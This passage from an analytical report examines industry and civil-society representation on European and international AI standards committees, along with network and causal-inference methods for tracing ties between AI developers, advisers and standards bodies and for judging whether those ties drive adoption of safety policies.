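| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others, not broken down | 29 | 20% |

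The campaigners' headline figure was that 55% came from corporations or consultancies. Corporations alone accounted for 38%, so industry has a majority only if consultants are counted as part of it. Counting them that way may often be right, since the consultancies' clients include large companies. But a consultant could also be working for a public agency or for no particular client, and without disclosure it is impossible to tell.

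More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which seem to have had only one person on the committee. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for American companies, the same number as civil society had. Microsoft, IBM and China's Huawei had four current employees each. The count is therefore better evidence that business has a large presence on the committee than that a few technology giants dominate it. Evidence of dominance has to come from what people do in meetings.

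The campaigners searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, added others named as members in those people's posts, and found a few more through conference profiles. Several sources told them the list looked accurate, but the campaigners could not confirm every name. They saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to advertise their role, but a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act can attract clients by mentioning the committee that writes its standards, while a civil servant gains less from doing so. A company that wants to keep its role quiet may tell its staff not to mention it, which would bias the count in the opposite direction.

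The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200, so at least 57 people were missing from the count. If there were exactly 200 experts, the share working for companies or consultancies would fall to 39% if none of the missing people did, and rise to 68% if all of them did.

The Commission has given two different answers about who sits on the committee. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry had a majority. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the members. The later answer relied on a questionnaire that the committee's task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. The Commission gave no response rate, and a self-employed consultant might have ticked "independent". The membership may also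 have changed, but the two answers are hard to compare without knowing who replied.

Some national bodies publish lists of their members. Companies made up more than half of the French AI committee, and civil society 4%. In Britain, which still takes part in European standardisation, two of the 89 members came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry. These lists are stronger evidence than the LinkedIn search because they do not depend on what people write about themselves online, and they concern the bodies that vote. However, they cover only three of the 34 bodies.

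Membership figures are also a poor guide to who does the work. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people followed the subject in practice and that no more than five wrote the standards.

### Industry expertise and the Ombudsman's inquiry

The Commission considers a strong industry presence a "functional feature" of technical standards. Turning a legal requirement into a test engineers can carry out takes detailed knowledge of the systems, and companies hold much of that knowledge. Companies are also the main users of the standards and can point out requirements that would be impossible to meet. The Commission added that more experts on consumers, workers and fundamental rights had joined this committee than usual for product safety. The EU funds some of this work, including an average of €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the European Trade Union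 Confederation, but that money has to cover standards on every subject, from machinery to AI.

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules like those for the Commission's expert groups. It asked for members' employers, consultants' clients and meeting minutes to be made public. The Commission replied that members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying that rule to JTC 21 would exclude all companies that provide AI systems, and much of the expertise.

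This is a good argument against excluding companies, but not against disclosing who the members work for. An expert from Microsoft could keep the same seat if the public knew who employed them. The Commission's other reasons were data protection, copyright and the possible effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model, which includes selling standards. Those reasons are more persuasive for withholding draft texts than for withholding a list of employers. The Commission does not have such a list, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The code of conduct also restricts what members may reveal about one another.

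The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened her inquiry in September 2025 after the campaigners complained. EU judges had already ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in access to them. The Commission argued that this ruling covers a standard only once the Commission has cited it, and so does not cover drafts and minutes. Anjinho pointed out in April 2026 that the court had not decided whether the public should also have access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. In her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she asked whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness.

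The European Ombudsman closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the summary in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged it to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made several suggestions. Her finding concerns the Commission's conduct, and the Commission could supervise the process properly even if the committee were badly unbalanced. Publishing members' employers would at least let other people check the committee's balance.

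### The international committee

The equivalent committee at ISO and IEC, SC 42, matters in Europe because JTC 21 often starts from its work. Corporate Europe Observatory examined JTC 21's published programme and found that more than a third of the standards in preparation were highly similar to international ones. The programme named editors for seven of the international standards, and six of those editors worked for companies. A Huawei vice-president chaired SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. The European organisations for consumers and workers have no automatic right to attend SC 42.

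The committee is much more varied by nationality. It has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, and each participating country has one vote. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees had never been involved in a more diverse standards process. Yet delegates from poorer countries often abstained because they had taken less part in the discussions. Expertise in the procedures can matter as much as expertise in AI, and it takes time and money to acquire. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures. Another said that large companies pay people well to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five.

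Broader participation can also slow a committee's work, which already takes between 18 months and three years. Some interviewees complained that people who could attend only some meetings reopened questions on which the committee had nearly agreed. Roberts and Ziosi recommend grants that let the same people attend regularly, which might both broaden participation and reduce these delays.

The researchers chose their interviewees to cover a wide range of views, so the study cannot show how common each view is. It also concentrated on standards for fairness in language models, where experts have less authority than they would on a purely technical question. American regulators, for example, may suspect discrimination when one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. One interviewee said it would be illegal in Britain to use a system that followed this rule. Engineering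 knowledge cannot decide which country's view of fairness is right. A standard for securing a model against theft would probably cause fewer such arguments.

Several frontier developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the formal committees. Cihon had complained about this absence in 2019. Interviewees explained that these companies have no tradition of standards work and little need for it, because competing language models, unlike internet equipment, do not have to work together. The companies prefer faster bodies that write documents resembling standards. The companies with the most influence on SC 42 are therefore not always the ones that build the most capable models, although Microsoft and Google develop both standards and models.

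### NIST and the safety institutes

NIST, the US standards agency, has tried to widen participation through what it calls zero drafts. It prepares a preliminary text, asks anyone interested to comment, and passes the result to the standards committees. An outsider can respond without paying a fee or learning the committee's procedures. The first text also comes from a public agency instead of a company's internal policy. Companies can still shape it, as the Frontier Model Forum tried to do with the draft on testing. Some civil society representatives told Roberts and Ziosi that commenting was no substitute for full membership, because the committee can change the text afterwards without them.

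Government AI safety institutes, some of which now call themselves security institutes, are further from the formal process. They develop methods for evaluating advanced models, but Roberts and Ziosi found that their connections with the formal standards bodies appeared weak. The American office is closer to the process than most because it is part of NIST. Two consortia, MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, have official liaisons with the international AI committees.

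The institutes work more closely with developers than the formal bodies do, and they sometimes hire people from these companies. Christiano, Burns and Cihon had all worked for developers or their subsidiaries before they joined the American office. These three appointments, all in one country, do not show what share of the institutes' staff have worked for a developer. The share could be substantial, because few other employers offer experience of testing the most capable models. However, a former employee may assume that one company's way of testing is the normal one.

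Roberts and Ziosi want the formal bodies to focus on well-established management practices and leave detailed technical specifications to the institutes and industry consortia, which can revise them more quickly. This makes sense given how fast the models change. But a formal standard might then require only that a developer test its model by a suitable method, while an institute or consortium decides which methods are suitable and what counts as passing. Consumer groups and trade unions that have spent years getting onto the formal committees would need to find a way into the institutes and consortia as well.

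## How are ties between developers, advisers and standards bodies measured?

Most evidence of cross-membership so far has come from individual careers, such as Christiano's and Karnofsky's. These careers show that people move between developers, advisory bodies and government offices, but not how common this is or which organisations it connects most closely. To find out, a researcher can list the people involved, record every organisation each of them belongs to, and count how many people each pair of organisations has in common. The membership records form a two-mode network, which links two kinds of thing, people and organisations. In *The Duality of Persons and Groups*, Breiger (1974) treated memberships as connecting both the people who share a group and the groups that share a member.

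### Counting shared members

This invented example has five people, labelled a to e. D1 and D2 are frontier developers, E is a third-party evaluator and S is a standards committee. A 1 means the person belongs to the organisation.

| Person | D1 | D2 | E | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| e | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If this table is called B, its transpose, Bᵀ, is the same table with the rows and columns swapped. Multiplying Bᵀ by B gives a new table with one row and one column for each organisation. Each entry comes from taking two columns of B, multiplying the two numbers in each person's row, and adding the five results. For D1 and S this gives 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 2, because only a and e have a 1 in both columns.

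| BᵀB | D1 | D2 | E | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **D1** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **D2** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **E** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| **S** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The diagonal gives the number of people in each organisation. D1 and S share two people, and D2 and S share one.

Large organisations tend to share more people with other organisations, so researchers usually adjust for size. One measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of shared people by the number of different people who belong to either organisation. D1 and S share two of five people, which gives 0.40, and D2 and S share one of four, which gives 0.25. Another measure divides the number of shared people by the membership of the smaller organisation. It ranks D2 (1.00) above D1 (0.67), because D2's only listed person sits on the committee.

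Dividing by combined membership works badly for a developer with thousands of staff. If D1 employed 3,000 people and two of them sat on the four-person committee, the score would be below 0.001. Dividing by the size of the committee would give 0.50, the share of seats held by D1's staff, which is much closer to what a worried outsider wants to know.

The score also depends on whether past roles are counted. Suppose e left D1 before joining the committee. D1 and S then share only one current member, so their score falls from 0.40 to 0.20, below that of D2 and S. But e may still have friends at D1 or own shares in it, so deleting the old job could hide a real tie. It is better to record when each role began and ended, and to count current and past ties separately.

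### Finding the best-connected members

The simplest measure of a member's position, or centrality, is degree, which counts its direct ties. S has a degree of 3 because it shares people with all three other organisations. D1 and E each have a degree of 2, and D2 has a degree of 1.

Betweenness measures how often a member lies on the shortest route between two others. For a member v, the formula is

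b(v) = Σ σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ

where σₛₜ is the number of shortest routes between two other members, s and t, and σₛₜ(v) is the number of those routes that pass through v. The sum covers every such pair. Among the four organisations, S scores 2, because D1 and E can each reach D2 only through the committee. The others score 0.

The same calculation works for people. The table below counts only the shortest routes between organisations.

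| Person | Organisations | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| b | 2 | 0.5 |
| c | 2 | 3 |
| d | 2 | 1 |
| e | 3 | 2.5 |

Person c comes first, even though e belongs to more organisations, because c is D2's only link to the network, while other people duplicate all of e's connections. If e resigned from everything, the four organisations would still form one network. The ranking is also sensitive to missing data. If the researcher had overlooked a second D2 employee on the committee, c's correct score would be 1.5, and e would come first.

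Reducing the original table to pairs of organisations loses information. Faust (1997) stressed that a two-mode network ties each person to a whole set of groups, not to one other person. In the example, each pair of D1, E and S shares two people, but the second table cannot show that one person, e, belongs to all three. Borgatti and Everett (1997), in *Network analysis of 2-mode data*, therefore adapted centrality and other measures to the original table. Centrality still measures only the opportunity to pass on ideas, since the table does not record whether someone such as c speaks at meetings.

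### Choosing which ties to count

Employment produces the most ties, and researchers can find many of them in online profiles, but the table counts a junior engineer and a chief executive equally, as 1 each. Board seats are fewer and usually public, and they come with formal power.

*From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) shows why it matters whether a researcher counts people or their employers. It compares the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, with the bodies responsible for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to other software. All but one of the leaders of the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, represent a permanent set of eight companies. MCP's own leaders join by invitation, and all work for the same eight companies. At the Task Force, by contrast, a randomly drawn group of active contributors chooses many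 of the leaders. If each company sent different people to the foundation and to MCP, a table of individuals would show no overlap between the two, while a table of employers would show almost complete overlap.

Funding ties, such as grants to evaluators, need a different kind of table that records who paid whom and how much. Equity is harder to record because people seldom have to disclose it. When Karnofsky joined the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, for example, a list of his jobs would not have shown that his wife owned shares in Anthropic. Adding all these ties into one score would treat a jointly written paper as equal to a seat on a board.

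Long contributor lists can also make people look more connected than they are. The contributors to the World Internet Conference report that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led include people from the British Standards Institution, the Chinese developer MiniMax and the safety organisation SaferAI. Some may only have commented on a draft. Connecting every pair in a list of 60 organisations creates 1,770 ties, many of them between people who have never spoken. A researcher can reduce this distortion by giving less weight to groups that almost everyone joins. Xavier, Rocha and Cortiz (2025), in *Who shapes Web standards?*, did this for the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web. They also divided the number of people an organisation sent to each group by the total it sent to all groups, so that large organisations would not seem more interested in a subject just because they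 sent more people.

Co-authorship is better evidence of contact, since people who write a paper together have normally exchanged ideas. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-author links stayed within AI safety or AI ethics. To test how far links between the two fields depended on a few people, they removed the 200 best-connected authors, and the figure rose to 89.7%. However, they had already excluded preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and everyone with only one paper in the sample. The second exclusion alone removed 78% of the authors, including anyone whose only paper was a collaboration between the two fields.

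A percentage like this also needs a baseline, because if nearly everyone worked on safety, most links would stay within safety by chance. Roytburg and Miller therefore kept the network fixed, shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the authors 1,000 times, and recalculated the percentage each time. The shuffled labels very rarely produced as much separation as the real ones.

Another group of experts can serve as the baseline. *Is the panel fair?* (2024) compares three panels from Italian research assessments, using one as a control. It links the panel members and their most central co-authors to the institutions where they studied or worked, and finds that pairs of these scholars systematically had fewer institutions in common in the control panel than in the other two. This suggests the other two were unusually close-knit for panels of this kind, though it does not show that their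 judgements were unfair.

### Shared wording and shared sources

Shared committee membership is an incomplete measure of ties, because members can disagree and organisations with no members in common can adopt the same text. Researchers therefore also compare documents. Guidance on AI in American schools is a good test because many state education departments wrote about the same subject within about three years, although it is not a safety standard in the usual sense. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed the documents of 35 states and Puerto Rico.

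To detect text reuse, the researchers compared these documents with model guidance from TeachAI, a non-profit initiative, and found 6,239 identical runs of ten words. This total overstates the copying because the runs overlap. A copied passage of 100 words, for example, counts as 91 runs. The researchers also used software that represents the meaning of each sentence as a list of numbers, which can reveal lightly reworded sentences, and found 88 close matches. Wyoming had used TeachAI's template word for word, while Utah and West Virginia had adapted it.

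The main weakness of text reuse as a measure is that a match does not show who copied whom, or whether both texts had a common source. TeachAI offered its text as a template, so the direction of copying is fairly clear in this case.

Citation tracing shows the direction of a tie, because a document names its source. Memon and colleagues found that the 36 documents cited 328 different sources, and 28 of the documents cited TeachAI. On average, two documents shared only about one in eight of their combined sources, and neighbouring states were no more alike than distant ones. The states relied on the same federal privacy laws and a few national non-profits. These non-profits were not independent of each other, since Code.org, which 16 documents cited, had helped to launch TeachAI.

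But a citation doesn't always mean that the writers used the source. The documents cited other states 61 times, but the writers took something specific and acknowledged it in only eight cases, as when North Dakota built on North Carolina's plan for introducing AI. The other 53 were footnotes, reading lists and similar pointers. Counting all 61 as diffusion would overstate it more than sevenfold. Citation tracing also misses unacknowledged copying, which is one reason to combine it with measures of text reuse.

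The same study shows that a list of members can be very misleading on its own. Of the 22 documents that credited contributors, 21 cited a non-profit, but only seven named one as a contributor. In most of these documents, then, ideas from outside organisations came through published material, so cross-membership data would have missed them.

### Evidence in public comments to regulators

Citations can also show what evidence reaches officials before they write a rule. American federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them. Some scholars fear that companies use this process to overwhelm regulators with technical material, a tactic known as information capture.

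In November 2026, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested this idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using 2,664 comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. They used a language model to extract the citations, sorted the sources by type, and compared groups of commenters after adjusting for comment length.

Comments from businesses contained fewer citations than those from most other groups. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Compared with businesses, universities cited research articles about eight times as often, and trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often. Trade associations often represent the same businesses, so some firms may leave legal arguments to them.

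More than half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, and businesses were not clearly more likely to do so than other commenters. But 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for about 55% of these self-citations. These 38 were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Preprints made up about 42% of all citations to research, 64% of businesses' citations to their own research and 38.5% of universities' citations to theirs. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues present it as a lead for further study.

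The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone allow information capture. Their evidence is convincing on the volume of citations, but a company that regulators already regard as the expert may not need to cite anyone, and it can also lobby in private. They did not examine how commenters used their sources, so a citation could be attacking a study rather than supporting it. They also could not measure any effect on the rules, because many of the proposals had not yet become rules. They left out comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, so the results describe organised commenters better than the public.

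### Words that appear together

Shared words and sources do not show whether two governments mean the same thing by "safety". Semantic network analysis approaches this question by recording which words appear near each other. A researcher moves a window of fixed length through a text and links two words if they appear together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. One common measure is

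NPMI = log[p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −log p(x,y)

where p(x) and p(y) are the shares of windows that contain each word, and p(x,y) is the share that contain both. A score of 0 is what chance would produce, and a score of 1 means that the words always appear together.

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) applied this method to policy documents from the EU, the United States and China, using a window of 15 words. In the EU documents, the closest neighbour of "safety" was "health", with a score of 0.52. In the American documents it was "robustness" (0.38), followed by "reliability". In the Chinese documents it was "stability" (0.24), followed by a term for testing. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use a common vocabulary to regulate fundamentally different things.

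That goes further than the evidence supports. The EU's AI Act often uses the stock phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights", which could explain much of the EU result. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so its neighbours are bound to differ from those of the English word. The documents also range from a detailed statute to a statement of diplomatic principles, and legal drafting follows its own conventions in any country.

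The main source of error is the analysts' own choices. Guo and Zhang chose the window length. For important words such as "AI" and "safety", they also kept some links that their statistical filter would have removed. These choices are reasonable, but other reasonable choices might give different neighbours. Repeating the analysis with windows of 10 and 30 words would show how much the result depends on window length.

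### Who agrees with whom

Discourse network analysis comes closest to measuring the shared beliefs in Haas's definition. A researcher reads speeches, articles or consultation replies and records each claim, who made it, and whether that person supported or rejected it. *Between welcome culture and border fence* (2021), which applies the method to German newspaper reports on refugees, defines a claim as a demand, proposal or criticism. This produces another two-mode table, B, with actors as rows and the claims they endorse as columns. Multiplying B by its transpose, in the order BBᵀ because the actors are the rows, gives the number of claims that each pair of actors both endorse. Actors who share many claims form a discourse coalition, even if they have never met.

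Lemke, Trein and Varone (2024), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence as a Policy Problem*, used a version of this method on 6,421 statements about AI by German politicians, officials, companies, interest groups and scientists between 2017 and 2019. They counted each issue once per document so that repetition would not inflate its count. For newspapers and parliament, they also adjusted for how active each speaker was, because some get far more coverage or speaking time than others. They found that the debate was fragmented. In the newspapers, for example, the health ministry discussed AI only in connection with health, and the transport ministry only in connection with transport.

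Lemke and colleagues linked actors to the issues they raised rather than the claims they endorsed. Two parties that often mention AI and jobs will therefore look close even if one wants to protect workers from automation and the other wants to speed it up. The study is useful for showing which issues actors pay attention to, but it cannot identify an epistemic community.

*Agentic Analysis for Agentic Infrastructure* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) records agreement and disagreement in the public discussions of two standards that help AI agents find and communicate with one another. Anyone can contribute to the first, ERC-8004, which belongs to the Ethereum blockchain project. Google started the second, A2A, and a committee of eight company representatives now governs it. A language model labelled 4,323 contributions by theme and by whether the writer supported, opposed or wanted to modify a proposal.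 Wang and Zhang then drew an agreement tie between people who took the same side on at least one theme, and a conflict tie between people who took opposite sides.

A small minority dominated both discussions, despite their very different rules. Agreement ties connected 14.8% of all possible pairs of people in ERC-8004, the open project, and 8.2% in A2A. Wang and Zhang suggest that open governance may help people converge, but conflict was also denser in ERC-8004, which is a reason to doubt this. ERC-8004 had 74 conflict ties among 66 people, or 3.4% of possible pairs, while A2A had 2,531 among 710 people, or 1.0%. The simplest explanation is that people in a small group interact more with each other, and so find more to agree and disagree about.

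The themes are also so broad that two people who supported rival security proposals would count as agreeing under "trust and security". This kind of error is the most serious one in discourse networks generally, because the analyst decides how finely to divide the claims. Categories that are too broad put everyone in one coalition, while overly narrow ones show no agreement at all.

### Databases and what they leave out

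Existing databases can reduce the work of building these tables. MIT's *AI Governance Map* uses a language model to analyse about 1,000 documents and identify which types of organisation propose rules, must follow them, enforce them or monitor their effects. Most of the documents come from the US federal government, and MIT warns that the model tends to find more in a text than is there. Because the map records types of organisation rather than named people, it cannot show cross-membership.

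Parliamentary records name the witnesses at hearings. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines industry influence in six hearings on AI held by a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. A researcher could check the witnesses at such hearings against committee membership lists and the bylines of safety papers. But a witness list shows only who spoke in public, and others may have helped draft the bill.

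Ties are only one part of an organisation's position. A consumer group could share members with every important committee and still lack the staff to read the drafts. *Shared Responsibility, Unequal Power*, which maps the organisations involved in EU digital regulation, covers their legal competencies and capacities as well as their connections.

Confidential committee lists leave the most obvious gap in the data. The W3C publishes its participants and their employers, and Xavier and colleagues used this information to show that half of the representatives in its main technical groups came from 20 of 397 organisations. But the W3C listed 147 people only as "invited experts", with no employer. CEN and CENELEC do not publish the members of JTC 21, so campaigners had to reconstruct the list from LinkedIn. If such a list misses half of the members at random, the counts of shared members fall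 by about half, but each organisation's share of the seats should stay roughly the same. Non-random gaps, which the LinkedIn search may have had, would distort the shares too.

Consultants' clients are harder to identify, because consultants are normally listed under the name of their own firm. Suppose that in the invented example D2 secretly pays d for advice. D2 then has two people on the committee instead of one, and c is no longer its only link to the other organisations, but the published table would show neither change.

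Informal contact seldom leaves a public record. Wang and Zhang could not see the A2A committee's meetings or Google's internal reviews, where participants may have settled some questions before anyone discussed them in public. Researchers can also ask people about such contacts. *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (2025) uses a questionnaire to ask decision makers which clubs, professional networks and regular gatherings they deal with, and to have them rate from 1 to 5 how much these influence their work. People may forget such contacts or prefer not to mention them. Asking both parties about the same relationship would help to check their answers, since a developer's policy staff may mention a dinner that an official left out.

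## Do these ties cause standards to be adopted?

An organisation can pass a rule to another through a member they share, but counting shared members does not show whether this happened. Researchers usually test for influence by checking whether organisations become more likely to adopt a rule after their contacts adopt it. The same pattern can appear without any influence, and with only about a dozen companies to study, other explanations are hard to rule out.

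### The usual model

Researchers divide time into periods. In each period they look only at organisations that have not yet adopted the rule, and fit the model

log[pᵢₜ / (1 − pᵢₜ)] = αₜ + βxᵢ + ρEᵢₜ

Here pᵢₜ is the chance that organisation i adopts in period t, so the left-hand side is the logarithm of its odds of adopting. The time term αₜ covers anything that affects every organisation equally in that period, and xᵢ is the organisation's own traits, such as its size. Eᵢₜ is its exposure, the share of its contacts that have already adopted, weighted by closeness. If a developer shares two people with a company that has adopted and one person with each of two companies that have not, its exposure is 2/4, or 0.5. The number ρ measures how strongly adoption is associated with exposure. Wu, Crawford and colleagues (2018) note in *Exposure, Hazard, and Survival Analysis of Diffusion on Social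 Networks* that most tests for a network effect are equivalent to a model of this kind.

Suppose a developer with no exposure has a 10% chance of adopting a testing rule this year. Its odds are 1 to 9, or 0.111. If its exposure is 0.5 and ρ is 1.5, the last term adds 0.75 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.12, to 0.235. The chance of adoption is then about 19%. Someone who estimated these numbers from real data might conclude that the developer's contacts had nearly doubled its chance of adopting. That would be true only if the contacts' adoption caused the difference.

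### Ties between similar firms

Homophily, the tendency of similar people or organisations to form ties with one another, is the best-known reason to doubt that these ties cause adoption. Imagine ten developers that do not influence one another. Five are worried about catastrophic risk, so they hire from the same small group of safety researchers, which ties them all to one another. The other five are unworried and have no ties. Each year, a worried firm that has not yet adopted a given standard has a 60% chance of doing so, while an unworried firm has a 10% chance.

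In the first year, three of the five worried firms adopt on average. The other two then have an exposure of 0.75, because three of their four contacts have adopted, while the unworried firms have an exposure of zero. In the second year, the worried firms again have a 60% chance of adopting and the unworried firms a 10% chance. A researcher who had not measured worry would attribute this whole gap to exposure and estimate ρ at about 3.5, although its true value is zero. The researcher could detect the mistake from the first year's results, because the tied firms adopted six times as often before any of them had an adopter to copy. But real firms can become more worried over time, so a gap that opened later could come from either influence or worry.

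Shalizi and Thomas (2010) proved in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that this problem is general. A firm's past behaviour is a clue to its hidden traits and, if similar firms form ties, to those of its contacts. Those traits affect what the contacts do next, so one firm's adoption will predict later adoption by its contacts whether or not it influences them. Different mixtures of homophily and influence can produce exactly the same data, so no statistical method can separate them from that data alone.

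Adding more variables helps only if they capture everything through which the hidden traits affect either adoption or the choice of contacts. For AI developers, that might mean measuring how worried the founders and managers were before they chose their advisers. Strong assumptions about the form of the relationships might also be enough, but Shalizi and Thomas could not think of any that were. Assuming that every relationship is linear, for example, is not enough.

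One-sided friendships have been used to try to separate influence from the effects of shared traits or environments. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, Joey should influence Ian more than the reverse, whereas a shared trait or environment should affect both equally. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler used this reasoning to argue that obesity spreads between friends. Shalizi and Thomas then ran 5,000 simulations of a network of 400 people who had no influence on one another. In about 77% of them, the named friend still appeared to have more influence, whereas a reliable test would give that result about half the time. Advice is also one-sided, since METR advises developers more than they advise METR, but the direction of that tie does not settle who or what caused a policy.

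Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and attribute to a shared trait what was caused by copying. In another simulation, people made a choice by coin flip and then kept copying random contacts, who tended to share a fixed trait with them. The choice became associated with the trait, even though the trait had no effect on it, and the association later changed sign. Similarly, if developers founded by safety researchers all adopted a rule, an observer might credit the founders' beliefs when the firms had merely copied one another.

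Shalizi and Thomas suggested some partial remedies. Researchers could try to calculate how large an apparent effect homophily alone could produce, and credit influence only if the observed effect is larger. Or they could divide the network into closely connected clusters and compare firms within the same cluster, assuming these firms share most of their hidden traits. Shalizi and Thomas expected clustering to reduce the problem but not, in general, to remove it. Clustering would also be difficult with frontier developers, because there are too few of them to form many clusters.

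### Deadlines, timing and small numbers

Organisations with ties also tend to face the same events. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats this as a separate problem that is equally hard to solve.

Companies that signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shared a deadline, the next summit in France. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, dates every public version of the twelve frameworks that developers have published. Seven first appeared between 3 and 17 February 2025, around the time of that summit. The deadline explains this timing much better than copying does, although all seven companies had earlier adopters they could have copied.

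The model's time term removes the effect of a deadline only if the deadline puts equal pressure on everyone. This deadline may have mattered more to companies with large policy departments, whose staff also create many of the ties.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twenty signatories, including four that joined after the summit. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not published a framework, among them the Chinese developers 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices. The Chinese developers probably had fewer ties to Western safety researchers than OpenAI had, but they also had different customers and a different government, so comparing them with OpenAI cannot isolate the effect of the ties.

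Sometimes the decision to adopt comes first and creates the tie. According to METR's *Published company policies*, METR offers example drafts and help to developers exploring safety policies, so a company that has already decided to write one has a reason to get in touch. Karnofsky joined Anthropic about sixteen months after its first policy took effect, so his job there cannot have caused that policy, though his earlier work with METR may have contributed to it. A list of people and employers without dates would not show whether the tie or the policy came first.

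Even with perfect data, the small number of developers would make it hard to distinguish an effect from chance. Suppose six of twelve developers have close ties to safety researchers, and five of those six adopt a rule early, compared with two of the other six. If chance alone decided which seven firms adopted early, a gap at least this large in favor of the tied firms would still appear about 12% of the time.

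The model also treats adoption as a single event, whereas companies keep revising their policies. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. In April 2026, for example, Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. Meta may have been following Anthropic, or both companies may have been responding to the same competition.

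### Arrivals and departures

Researchers can learn more when they know the date an expert joined a company. They can compare the company before and after that date, then compare the change with what happened over the same period at a similar company that gained no expert. If both companies followed the same trend beforehand and only one later departed from it, a fixed difference between them, such as one always having worried more about safety, cannot be the reason.

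*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) shows how to collect some of the necessary data. It uses AI workers' profiles to identify moves between firms, and dates each move by the year the new job began. Those dates are too coarse for studying frontier safety policies, seven of which appeared within about two weeks. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) concentrates on leaders, linking about 60 people to around 40 organisations, and says their moves contributed to several major shifts in the industry. That may be right, but a map of who moved where cannot establish it without a comparison with similar companies that gained or lost nobody.

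Companies also choose whom to hire. A developer that has decided to take safety more seriously may recruit a safety expert for that reason, and might have changed its policy without the recruit. Departures unrelated to a company's plans are therefore better evidence than arrivals of whether experts change policy. For instance, economists have studied sudden deaths of directors and compulsory retirement.

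In *Shared Directors, Shared Decisions*, Shi (2025) used the retirement ages that many American boards set for directors, usually 70, 72 or 75. When the only director two firms share passes such an age, the tie often ends for a reason unrelated to either firm's plans. Shi estimated that a shared director raises by 1.01 percentage points the chance that one firm follows the other in making a large dividend increase, and by 0.27 points the chance that it follows the other in starting to pay dividends. For four of the eight types of decision studied, the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. As a check, Shi looked at periods after the tie had ended and found that the director's age no longer made a significant difference.

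The study drew on thousands of firms, and nobody could detect effects of this size among twelve developers. A single departure can still be worth examining. Collin Burns reportedly lost the directorship of the US government's AI centre because he had once worked for Anthropic, not because of his views on any particular standard. A researcher could compare the centre's drafts from before and after he left, but the officials who removed him may also have wanted to change the centre's policy.

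### When a law changes one firm and not its contact

Researchers can also find an event that directly changes one organisation's practices and check whether its contacts change too. *Peer Effects in Corporate Governance Practices* (Foroughi, Marcus and colleagues, 2022) does this with laws that American states passed at different times, which made it harder for shareholders to sue company directors. Firms covered by these laws tended to adopt measures that protect managers, such as defences against hostile takeovers. The researchers asked whether firms in other states did the same if they shared a director with a covered firm.

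The study counted only directors whom the firms already shared before the law passed, so the law cannot have created the tie. Firms that share directors may well have similar preferences, but that does not explain why a firm changed just after another state passed a law affecting a contact, meaning a firm with which it shared a director. The main result, as Marcus (2021) summarises it, is that when the laws raised an index of measures that entrench managers by one point at a firm's contacts, the index rose by 0.333 points at the firm itself. The effect was stronger when the shared director sat on the committee responsible for governance, and weaker when the rest of the board had more experience.

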